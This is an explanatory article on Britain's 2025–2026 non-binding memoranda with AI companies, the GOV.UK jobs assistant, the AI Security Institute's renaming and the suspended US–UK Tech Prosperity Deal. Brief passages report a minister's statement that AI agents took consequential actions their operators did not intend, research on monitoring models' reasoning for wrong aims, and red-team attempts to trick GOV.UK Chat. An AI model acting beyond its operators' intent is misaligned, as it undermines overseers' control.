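# UK government deals with AI firms and the 2025 US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal

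## Why Britain sought agreements with AI companies

In 2025 the British government signed several agreements that ministers hoped would bring artificial intelligence (AI), and investment in it, to the United Kingdom. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, the American developers of Claude and ChatGPT, and with other AI companies. These memoranda set out shared intentions and had no legal force. On 18 September 2025 the government signed another memorandum, the Tech Prosperity Deal, with the United States, covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. American technology companies said that week they would invest £31 billion in British AI and computing. By late 2026 the United States had suspended the deal, OpenAI had paused its British data centre project, Stargate UK, and Microsoft had left the site of its planned British supercomputer.

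### Slow growth and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Keir Starmer's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, made economic growth its main aim. It wanted Britain to grow faster than any other member of the G7 group of large advanced economies. The Institute for Government called this ambition daunting in *How the centre of government can design better growth policy* (2026). Productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by an average of 2.2 per cent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5 per cent in the decade after it, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters*. By the third quarter of 2025, GDP per person was only 0.8 per cent above its pre-pandemic level. At the earlier rate of growth, that increase would have taken about seven months, according to *Mountain climbing* (Christensen, Cominetti and colleagues, 2026).

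Low investment accounts for much of Britain's weak productivity. Christensen and colleagues found that the UK had the lowest investment rate of the 20 high-income countries they compared, and that this explained its entire productivity gap with France. Low investment helps explain why ministers were drawn to data centres, which are very large private investments. Productivity had begun to recover before the first AI agreement, rising 3.4 per cent in the six quarters after early 2024, so any estimate of the agreements' effect on later growth has to allow for that upturn.

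Within days of the election, ministers asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a plan for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published his *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which made 50 recommendations, on 13 January 2025, and Starmer endorsed it the same day. Clifford wrote that it was hard to imagine Britain reaching its G7 target without AI, and that wider use of AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. That figure is weak support for a national strategy because it came from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK.

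A large part of the plan concerned computing power, or "compute". Clifford wanted the public sector to control a small amount of it, private companies to build and run more in Britain, and allied countries to supply some through reciprocal agreements. For the public part, he recommended that the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers, grow at least twentyfold by 2030. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025), the government set aside over £1 billion for this expansion, out of a public computing budget of up to £2 billion.

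For the private part, Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, designated areas where the government helps data centres get planning permission and power. Ministers chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first zone. According to the government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a private partner would start there with 100 megawatts of capacity and might later reach 500. By July 2025 the government had received more than 200 bids to host zones. It forecast that by 2030 the country would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centre capacity, three times what the country had at the time.

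An AI data centre needs specialised chips (mostly GPUs made by the American company Nvidia), land, a grid connection large enough to run the chips, and a customer who will pay for the capacity. The planned supercomputer at Loughton in Essex has had problems with both its grid connection and its customer. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reported that grid power had been delayed until the 2030s. Microsoft, which would have been the main tenant, has withdrawn, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*.

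Clifford also wanted the state to become a better customer for AI. Departments would look for promising uses, test them cheaply and spread the ones that worked. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* calls this sequence "Scan > Pilot > Scale". It also recommends "two-way partnerships" with AI suppliers, in which officials would learn about coming products and tell the companies what public services needed. The 2025 memoranda with companies closely fit that description.

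The last recommendation was to create a unit, UK Sovereign AI, that could invest in companies, form joint ventures and offer AI firms data, sites and help with recruitment. In return, the unit was to secure economic benefits for Britain and some influence over how advanced AI is governed. Clifford's slogan was that Britain should be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". The government later gave the unit up to £500 million.

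### Why the plan led to American firms

Britain could not buy or build most of this alone. The United States holds about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). By the British government's count, the largest cloud companies had committed more than $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025 alone, while Britain planned to spend at most £2 billion of public money by 2030. Clifford described the UK as a medium-sized country with tight public finances and concluded that it had to attract private capital from abroad.

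Britain had companies to build on, including the chip designer Arm and Wayve, which develops self-driving technology. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, though it belongs to an American group. But Clifford did not expect the market alone to pay for a new challenger to the leading AI developers within two or three years. When the UK government announced its agreement with OpenAI in July 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that Britain could not be at the front of AI development "without companies like OpenAI" (*OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*). Kirkwood (2026) is more critical, writing in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that Starmer's ministers were largely counting on American investment for AI-led growth.

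This did not fit easily with the word "sovereign". Clifford used "sovereign compute" for capacity that the public sector owns or allocates. The UK government's July 2025 roadmap defined sovereignty more loosely, as the ability to act independently "where it matters most", and rejected self-sufficiency as a goal. Capacity from foreign suppliers would count if it was located in Britain and served national priorities. The government also wrote in the roadmap that partnerships with Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere would give the UK a "stake" (quotation marks in the original) in advanced AI, though the Anthropic memorandum gives Britain no shares in the company.

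The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* defends the looser definition, calling it counterproductive to equate sovereignty with full control over technology and to treat every dependence as a weakness. That is a fair point about a country of Britain's size, but it does not settle how much control a government gains from a data centre on its soil when a foreign company owns the chips and decides who may use them. The American government had its own interest in these agreements, since exporting American AI was one of the three pillars of the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025.

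### Three kinds of agreement

Newspapers often called all of the 2025 announcements "deals", but they took three different forms.

| | Company memorandum | Tech Prosperity Deal | Investment pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The British technology secretary and the head of one AI company | The British and American governments | Nobody has to; the company announces it |
| What is promised | Joint work and talks on public services, security research and infrastructure | Cooperation on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology | A sum of money or a number of chips, usually over several years |
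| Can anyone enforce it? | No | No, and either government can leave by written notice | No, unless the company also signs a contract |
| Does public money move? | No; a purchase needs a separate decision | No; neither government commits funds | Not directly, though the state may help with planning and power |

The two best-known company memoranda are the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). Both end with the same clause, under which the memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and leaves future procurement open. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* points out that ministers who had signed with OpenAI could still accept an offer from Anthropic.

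The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* similarly creates no legal obligations, and it ties its operation to progress on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the two governments' tariff and trade arrangement of May 2025. A tariff dispute could therefore stall a research programme on fusion energy or quantum computing.

Investment pledges have no standard form. In *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, the press release that lists the pledges of September 2025, the UK government wrote that one company "is announcing" an investment, another "will invest" and a third "has committed" to provide capacity. It also wrote that the £31 billion had been "injected into the UK today", but Microsoft, whose share was by far the largest, planned to spend its money over four years.

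The difference in wording affects what each side can be held to. Suppose a department wants an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. If the department and a company agree that they "will explore" the idea, a few meetings fulfil the promise, and neither side owes the other anything if the talks lead nowhere. If the company announces that it "intends to invest" £1 billion in a British data centre to run such services, the public can judge it against that sum, but its board can still delay or cancel the project and the minister has no claim against it. Under a signed purchase contract, the company must deliver a described service by a given date, the department must pay for it, and either can sue if the other fails.

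DSIT and Anthropic agreed in their memorandum to explore how AI could improve access to government information online. Anthropic later announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, starting with help for people looking for work. A memorandum can therefore lead to a project, but only through a further decision that it does not oblige anyone to take.

### The AI Security Institute

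Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) was an asset that the companies wanted access to and few other governments could offer. Founded by Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in 2023, it tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and Clifford credited it with being the first such institute to test leading models before release. On 14 February 2025 Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The government announced the new name and the Anthropic memorandum in the same press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

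Under its new name, the institute would concentrate on risks such as AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Officials wrote that it would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and closer links with the defence and intelligence agencies.

Kyle said that the institute's work would not change under its new name. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. On this view, a narrower brief protects the institute's scientific work from political arguments about speech, and public confidence in AI security makes it easier to spread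 AI through the economy.

Critics saw the change as a retreat. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that Sunak had also asked the institute to study societal questions, including manipulation of public opinion and bias in public services, and that the institute had invited grant applications on those subjects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Meyer that the change risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed, with no sign of who else would take them on. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different objection in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, arguing that using advanced AI in defence is itself a security risk because the models are vulnerable to cyber-attack.

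The critics have the stronger argument on bias, since the government itself ruled the subject out. Meyer also suggested that the institute no longer appeared to be studying the danger of AI escaping human control, but the evidence for this is weaker. Although the press release does not mention that danger, in the roadmap five months later officials still described the institute's job as "AI safety and security work", including analysis of the risks from the most advanced models.

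Meyer saw the renaming as part of a British effort to fall into line with the Trump administration. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The agreement with Anthropic raised a separate difficulty because Kyle's department now ran both the institute that tests Anthropic's models and a partnership to find uses for them in public services.

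### Timeline

- 13 February 2025: DSIT and Anthropic sign their memorandum; Kyle announces the AI Security Institute's new name the next day.
- May 2025: Britain and the United States agree the Economic Prosperity Deal on tariffs and trade.
- 21 July 2025: DSIT and OpenAI sign their memorandum.
- 16 September 2025: The British government announces £31 billion of investment pledges, together with Stargate UK.
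- 18 September 2025: The two governments sign the Tech Prosperity Deal at Chequers, the prime minister's country house.
- December 2025: The United States suspends the deal amid disagreements over trade and digital rules.
- February 2026: The Financial Times reports that talks have restarted, according to Kirkwood.
- April 2026: OpenAI pauses Stargate UK.
- August 2026: The new government of Andy Burnham signals that it will discuss Britain's Digital Services Tax with Washington.
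- 22 September 2026: Burnham prepares to announce a defence AI deal with the United States, as Koopman (2026) reports in *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*.
- 19 October 2026: Microsoft confirms that it has left the Loughton project, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

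## The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Peter Kyle signed the Anthropic memorandum on 13 February 2025. Kyle signed a similar one with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the company announced it on 21 July (OpenAI, 2025). Both texts are short and contain no budget, deadline or end date, so how much each company promised depends mainly on the verbs used.

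### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to do

| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | The two sides "are collaborating to explore" how AI could help people find government information and services online | They "will collaborate to identify opportunities" across government and the private sector; this "may include" work on justice, defence and education |
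| Infrastructure | They "intend to deepen" the partnership by exploring, among other things, the supply chain for advanced AI | OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the Action Plan's goals; this "may include exploring" a part in AI Growth Zones |
| Research and AISI | They "will continue" their research collaboration on capabilities and security risks | They "will collaborate to improve understanding" of those risks; this "may include expanding" OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI |

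The clauses that the UK government agreed with OpenAI use "will" only for activities, such as collaborating or identifying routes, and never for a product or a sum of money. The more concrete ideas all follow "may". A few meetings about possible sites would satisfy the infrastructure clause. Two months after the agreement, OpenAI announced Stargate UK as a separate investment pledge.

On public services, the UK government's memorandum with Anthropic focuses on online access to government and makes privacy and public trust core principles of the work. The OpenAI memorandum covers the whole of government and much of the private sector, with training workshops and public engagement as further options. It would be hard to show that either side had broken so broad a promise. The Anthropic commitment is easier to check because it concerns a particular kind of service.

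Anthropic and DSIT also listed subjects to explore later, including scientific research, support for start-ups and universities, and the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models. The index could give officials early evidence of how AI is changing work, though only from Anthropic's customers.

Under their closing clause, both memoranda have no legal force and are "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so any contract between a department and the company keeps its own terms. The last sentence, that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", is awkwardly worded but seems to mean that signing neither earns a company a government contract nor rules one out.

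### Nvidia, Cohere and Google

Nvidia's memorandum of 9 June 2025 concerns telecoms research. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025), the company "intends" to give British universities software, computing power and training for research on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The two sides left resources and timelines to later agreements, and the memorandum contains no promise to supply chips for commercial AI data centres.

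A week later DSIT published its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025). In it, Cohere makes a firmer promise than Anthropic or OpenAI did, that it "will provide" researchers on DSIT fellowships with its latest models and expert support. The memorandum also has a section on defence, where cooperation might include training and "informing the development of policy positions", which would give a supplier a part in making policy.

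Google made two agreements with the government in 2025, and some press reports have confused them. On 9 July, Google Cloud, which sells computing services, agreed to help public bodies replace old computer systems and to aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory, has only a supporting role, advising officials on new technology. The UK government's *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy* says the arrangements may depend on later commercial agreements.

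DeepMind's own memorandum followed on 11 December 2025. Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, signed it with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), British scientists "will receive priority access" to the company's newest scientific tools, including AlphaGenome, for studying DNA, and the weather model WeatherNext. DeepMind will also "seek to develop" a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum.

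The DeepMind memorandum lasts 36 months and has several terms that the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda lack. Signing "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for contracts. Neither side intends to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in later purchases, and they may not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. Because its wording is firmer, outsiders can check whether scientists got priority access, but ministers could not compel DeepMind to provide it.

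DSIT was still signing memoranda shortly before its abolition. On 8 June 2026 the government published memoranda with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Synthesia, a London company that makes AI-generated video. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) extends a research partnership with AISI to public services, skills and the creative economy. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Synthesia on AI opportunities* (2026) focuses more on AI skills for workers and learners.

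### The GOV.UK assistant

Six weeks after signing with Anthropic, DSIT began looking for a company to help build an AI agent for GOV.UK. An agent carries out tasks, such as filling in forms, as well as answering questions. DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), a notice of 25 March, invited firms that were developing agents with their own large language models. Consultancies and companies that install or license other firms' AI could join the first stage only as another bidder's partner. DSIT said it had already used "two-way partnerships with AI vendors" to learn what the technology could do.

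The competition opened on 18 August. DSIT's tender notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), valued the contract at £0, gave companies until 12 September to bid and based the award on a technical evaluation. The winner would work unpaid on a 12-month pilot, according to *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), a notice from the technology trade body techUK. Paid contracts for work such as security, data engineering and testing would probably follow. The government would own the finished product. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* gave late 2027 as the earliest date for a national service. Five months earlier, DSIT had hoped to start the national stage in 2026/27.

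On 27 January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic would help build and pilot the assistant. It won the work through an open competition, though the memorandum probably gave it a head start. Anthropic wrote that it had been working with DSIT on AI in government services since signing the memorandum, and described the assistant as one of the first major outcomes. A rival that first heard of the project from the March notice would have had less time to learn what officials wanted.

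The assistant would give jobseekers career advice, help them find training and direct them to the right service for their circumstances. It would also remember earlier conversations, so people would not have to explain their situation each time. Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside civil servants at the Government Digital Service (GDS), the team that runs GOV.UK, until the government can maintain the system itself.

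The UK government's January announcement, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, gave the pilot's expected start as "later this year". It is unclear whether the pilot has begun. The tender's estimated end date was 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to 1 April 2027, so a late start would leave little time for testing under the original terms.

In a separate project with a similar purpose, the Incubator for AI, the government's in-house team of engineers, will spend a year in the Liverpool City Region building tools to help 16- to 24-year-olds into jobs and training. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026), work starts in January 2027, the tools will be publicly owned, and trained advisers will decide what support each person gets.

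GDS has separately moved GOV.UK Chat, a tool that uses published government guidance to answer questions, to Anthropic's Claude. It originally built the tool on OpenAI's technology, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). More than 10,000 people tried Chat in two pilots and asked it about 26,000 questions. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest test to 90 per cent, and the safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick the tool into giving harmful or inappropriate answers. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, slower than GDS wanted.

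These are good results for a public pilot, but they do not show how much Claude contributed, because GDS credited the gain in accuracy to its own data scientists as well as to better models. GDS also reported that 73 per cent of surveyed app users found Chat useful, but that figure appears to rest on 45 responses. In September 2026, GDS's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) still described Chat as experimental. It is also unclear whether the memorandum led to the move to Claude, because the product manager said that the team had tested several models, including open-source ones, and chosen on accuracy and speed.

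### OpenAI and the "no trials" answer

OpenAI's memorandum had produced fewer visible results. In March 2026, eight months after the signing, DSIT said in response to a freedom-of-information request that it had run no trials under the memorandum. The Guardian reported the response, and the department cited the use of ChatGPT by Ministry of Justice staff.

Both statements can be true, because one department can buy ChatGPT under an ordinary contract while another tests nothing under the memorandum. OpenAI and DSIT named justice as one area for possible work, but this does not establish that their memorandum led to the ministry's use of ChatGPT. The government was already using OpenAI's models before July 2025. When it announced the memorandum, it wrote that officials already used OpenAI's GPT-4o in Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to policy consultations.

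DSIT and OpenAI had promised only to look for opportunities, so the lack of trials did not breach their memorandum. But it does count against ministers' description of the memorandum as a partnership that would transform public services. Anthropic's memorandum, which came five months earlier, had a narrower aim, and DSIT followed it with a tender, a timetable and a team at GDS. There seems to have been no comparable project under the OpenAI memorandum.

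### What the AISI clauses added

AISI was working with both companies before they signed. Anthropic agreed only to continue its research with the institute. OpenAI and DSIT raised the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information, along with joint safety research and work on safeguards. Neither memorandum names a model, test or date, or requires the company to let AISI examine a model before release.

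DeepMind offered more, agreeing to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) "priority technical access" to its most advanced models and to share more information about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The two also made a separate research agreement. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says they will share data and publish together, beginning with research on AI's effect on the economy and on ways to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it is pursuing the wrong aims. This research is new, but AISI had already worked with DeepMind for two years, including on model testing.

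AISI's access under all these memoranda depends on the companies' goodwill. If a company refused to let the institute test its next model, the memoranda would give ministers no remedy. The need for that access has grown. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in September (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026) that AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had taken consequential actions over the summer that their operators did not intend. Narayan also cited AISI tests in which the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

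### Who took over from DSIT

Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT in July 2026. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. GDS went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, as did telecoms, the subject of Nvidia's memorandum. Narayan became AI minister in both the Cabinet Office and the renamed business department, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*.

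The government's fact sheet does not assign the memoranda to anyone. By subject, most of their contents now fall to the Cabinet Office. Anthropic's assistant is an exception, because the Cabinet Office leads on AI adoption but the engineers building the assistant work for another department. DeepMind's memorandum may be the easiest to carry over, since Kendall's department made it "on behalf of the Crown". None of the memoranda needs a formal transfer to continue, but a new minister who lost interest could let any of them lapse without announcing it.

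In August, MPs were still asking where DSIT's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). Donna Phillips, chair of the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, told Computer Weekly that Narayan's promotion was a positive sign but that the move could slow work on AI regulation.

### Dependence, data and influence

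Critics worry that Britain will come to depend on a few American suppliers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The terms of the GOV.UK tender lend some support to this concern, because few small companies have their own large language model or can afford a year of unpaid work. techUK acknowledged that the unpaid terms would limit who took part. The company that does the free pilot also learns how the service works before paid contracts become available.

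Kyle argued that the state gets better terms by negotiating as one customer. When he announced the Google Cloud agreement, he said that hundreds of public bodies had been "going it alone" against large technology companies. The agreement was partly meant to free departments from old contracts that made it hard to move their data elsewhere. Negotiating together can lower prices, but it can also lead many public bodies to the same supplier at once.

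GOV.UK Chat is better evidence for the government's side. GDS replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, designed the system so that it could upgrade to new ones, and keeps its choice under review. This shows that Britain can avoid depending on a single AI developer. Switching will probably be harder with the jobs assistant, which would remember people's circumstances and guide them through several services. Both developers are also American, and GDS runs Claude on Amazon's platform, so the switch doesn't show that Britain can do without American developers.

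The memoranda contain little about citizens' data. The Anthropic text names privacy as a principle, but the OpenAI text does not mention personal data, although it covers sensitive areas such as justice and defence. The memoranda are non-binding and give the companies no right to anyone's records, and data protection law applies whatever the two sides sign. DeepMind's memorandum states this explicitly.

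The risk to privacy comes from the projects that follow GOV.UK Chat, which draws only on published guidance and cannot yet connect users to an adviser who can see their personal information. An assistant that gives individual career advice needs much more information about its users. Anthropic has promised that people will control what the assistant remembers and can opt out at any time. Those promises do not cover how long the company or its hosting provider may keep the data, or whether either may use it for anything else. The contract for the pilot would have to set those terms.

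The memoranda may also give companies influence over a government that has to regulate them. Engadget suggested that regulators who come to depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour the company in policy decisions. ITPro's *The UK government is teaming up with Google Cloud* noted that Kyle had already been accused of courting technology companies too closely. Cohere's memorandum supports this worry most, because its defence section openly allows a supplier to help shape policy.

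DSIT held an open competition for the GOV.UK assistant, and there is no evidence that it favoured Anthropic in the judging. In December 2025, after bidding for the assistant had closed, DSIT also added a clause on conflicts of interest to DeepMind's memorandum. Anthropic's memorandum has no such clause. Even after the break-up of DSIT, one department, the Cabinet Office, both promotes AI across the civil service and houses the institute that tests its suppliers' models.

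## The Tech Prosperity Deal between the two governments

Donald Trump and Keir Starmer signed the Tech Prosperity Deal at Chequers during Trump's state visit. Unlike the company memoranda, which concern what one firm might do in Britain, it sets out what the two governments might do together. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the transatlantic business group BritishAmerican Business, counts 27 commitments: eight on AI, eight on nuclear energy, seven on quantum technology, and four on other subjects, including 6G. "Commitment" is too strong a word, because the governments wrote only that they "intend" to collaborate.

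### What the governments planned to do on AI

The AI section of the text published by the White House gives the most detail on joint research programmes. American bodies such as the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation would work with DSIT and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, to build AI models and datasets for biotechnology, fusion energy and medicine, including treatments for cancer and rare diseases. Joint funding schemes could pay for the work. Computing time could come from the two countries' public research computers (the US National AI Research Resource and Britain's AI Research Resource) through their existing review processes. British teams might therefore be able to apply for time on American machines, but the deal does not reserve any for them.

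The governments also planned to work on automated laboratories and to update an existing partnership between DSIT and the Department of Energy. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for missions to the Moon and Mars. The abolition of DSIT in July 2026 did not by itself end any of these plans, because the research clause also covers "other relevant departments".

In a shorter item that has caused more argument, the two governments say they intend to collaborate on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", but they did not define the phrase or name any law or regulator. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the deal could shape British law and regulation over the coming years. In the preamble, the governments credited both countries with "pro-innovation legal and regulatory regimes". British ministers could cite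 those words to argue that existing law meets the standard, and American negotiators could cite them to oppose a new British law on AI.

The two sides would also promote American and British AI exports, offering other countries "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The terms are formally equal, but American companies have far more to sell because they make most of the chips and own most of the leading models. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, as saying that through the deal the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack" and advancing pro-innovation policies worldwide.

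Under the last AI item, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are to work towards best practice in measuring AI models and setting standards for them, improve their understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The governments described this as "advancing" the partnership, so it existed before the deal. They did not plan a joint test of any model or promise to share results. The AI part of the memorandum refers to security rather than "safety", a word that appears only once, in the part on nuclear energy.

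Progress on this item seems to have been slow. Wilton Park's *Technology and innovation* (2026) reports that people at a February 2026 conference on UK–US cooperation were still discussing the "potential for closer collaboration" between AISI and American bodies. It is unclear what the two institutes have done together since the signing.

### Nuclear energy, quantum technology and 6G

The nuclear part contains the deal's most precise targets. Regulators would aim to review reactor designs within two years and license sites within one, and both countries would stop relying on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. For quantum technology, the governments planned a taskforce to compare the performance of quantum computers, a competition to find useful algorithms, and an exchange programme for industry. They also planned joint research and standards work on 6G. On the day of the signing, the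 American telecommunications agency, NTIA (2025), announced a further memorandum with a British department on carrying out the deal.

### How the deal starts and ends

The deal is not binding and commits no money, so each research programme needs its own budget decision in London and Washington, and ministers can leave a programme unfunded without breaking a commitment.

The memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff arrangement of May 2025. The governments did not define "substantive progress" or say who would judge it. By December 2025, the two sides had settled the outline of a deal on pharmaceuticals and Britain had agreed to let in more American beef, but talks on steel had stalled. Britain could argue that this was substantive progress, but nobody had authority to decide the matter if the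 United States disagreed.

If either government gives written notice to leave the deal, the two are meant to agree an end date. If they cannot, the deal ends 180 days after the notice. If the United States had given notice on 16 December 2025 and the two had failed to agree a date, the deal would have ended on 14 June 2026. Neither government appears to have given notice.

The memorandum has no suspension clause, but the American government did not need one because the deal was non-binding and it could stop work whenever it chose. The condition about the Economic Prosperity Deal gave it a reason it could cite for stopping.

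The uncertain start date also affects the deadlines. The governments intended to convene a ministerial working group within six months of the deal taking effect, and to hold a formal review within twelve months and every year after that. If the deal took effect at signing, the group was due by 18 March 2026 and the first review by 18 September 2026. If the condition has never been met, neither period has started. The deal had been on hold for three months by the March date, and it is unclear whether the working group has ever met.

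### The suspension in December 2025

The New York Times first reported that the United States had paused the deal, and British officials confirmed it on 16 December. According to *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, the officials also confirmed that Peter Kyle, by then the trade secretary, had visited the United States the week before and that both sides had agreed to continue negotiating in January. Starmer's spokesman would not discuss the details of what he called "live negotiations", and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters.

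According to the New York Times, the US paused the deal because American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, its Digital Services Tax and its restrictions on food. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) attributed the pause to American complaints about British rules on food and industrial goods. Food rules are the best-supported explanation because both reports mention them.

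Ministers replied that the May arrangement had allowed more American beef into Britain without lowering British food standards. They also insisted that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or tax.

The Digital Services Tax takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to groups with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. The tax raises about £800 million a year, according to IT Pro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. British officials justified it by arguing that these companies pay tax on their profits in one place and create value in another. The first Trump administration called it discrimination against American firms and threatened tariffs, as Kirkwood recounts. Starmer's government came close to cutting it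 in return for lower American tariffs, but kept it.

The Online Safety Act requires technology companies to protect users from harmful content, and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces it. Kirkwood thinks online safety rules may be even more contentious in Washington than the tax.

If the Digital Services Tax was among the reasons for the pause, the American government was reading the memorandum's condition too broadly. Americans for Tax Reform, a campaign group in Washington, had complained that the US–UK trade deal did "nothing to stop" the tax or Britain's competition rules for digital markets. Britain could therefore have carried out all its tariff promises and still kept the tax. But because the two governments had not agreed on a test of progress, British ministers had nobody to appeal to.

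### Talks and tariff threats in 2026

The two governments have tentatively restarted work, with senior officials discussing civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, Christy reported for Reuters on 25 February, citing the Financial Times. Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Both subjects fall within the deal, and neither has much to do with the disputed British rules. If the report is right, the condition does not block the whole memorandum, and American officials can revive the parts they want, leaving the rest on hold.

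Pressure over the tax grew. In April Trump threatened to "impose a big tariff on the UK" (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In June he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on European Union countries planning new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Britain had left the EU and already had its tax, so the threat did not obviously apply to Britain.

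The American government applied it to Britain anyway. In August it warned that the 100 per cent threat was "not a bluff", and Andy Burnham's new government signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). According to a Politico report that Kirkwood cites, ministers would drop the tax only once "a global solution" existed to replace it. No such solution is in place, so the government can talk to Washington while it continues to collect the tax.

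Before taking office, Burnham gave American companies some reason to worry by suggesting that the next government would enforce regulation more strongly and drop the "tech boosterism" of the Starmer years. But days before he became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that the new government would not target American technology firms. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) revealed those contacts in September. That month, British civil society organisations wrote to Burnham and the chancellor, urging them to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies. Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026) contains the full letter.

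Britain's relations with the EU caused another dispute. In June Kyle proposed a technology partnership with the EU modelled on the American one, according to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026). In September, Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026) reported that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, had said British alignment with EU rules was complicating efforts to expand the 2025 trade deal. Britain and the EU still went ahead, and by late November technology companies and trade bodies had welcomed proposals for a UK–EU "digital partnership" covering AI and cybersecurity, according to *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026).

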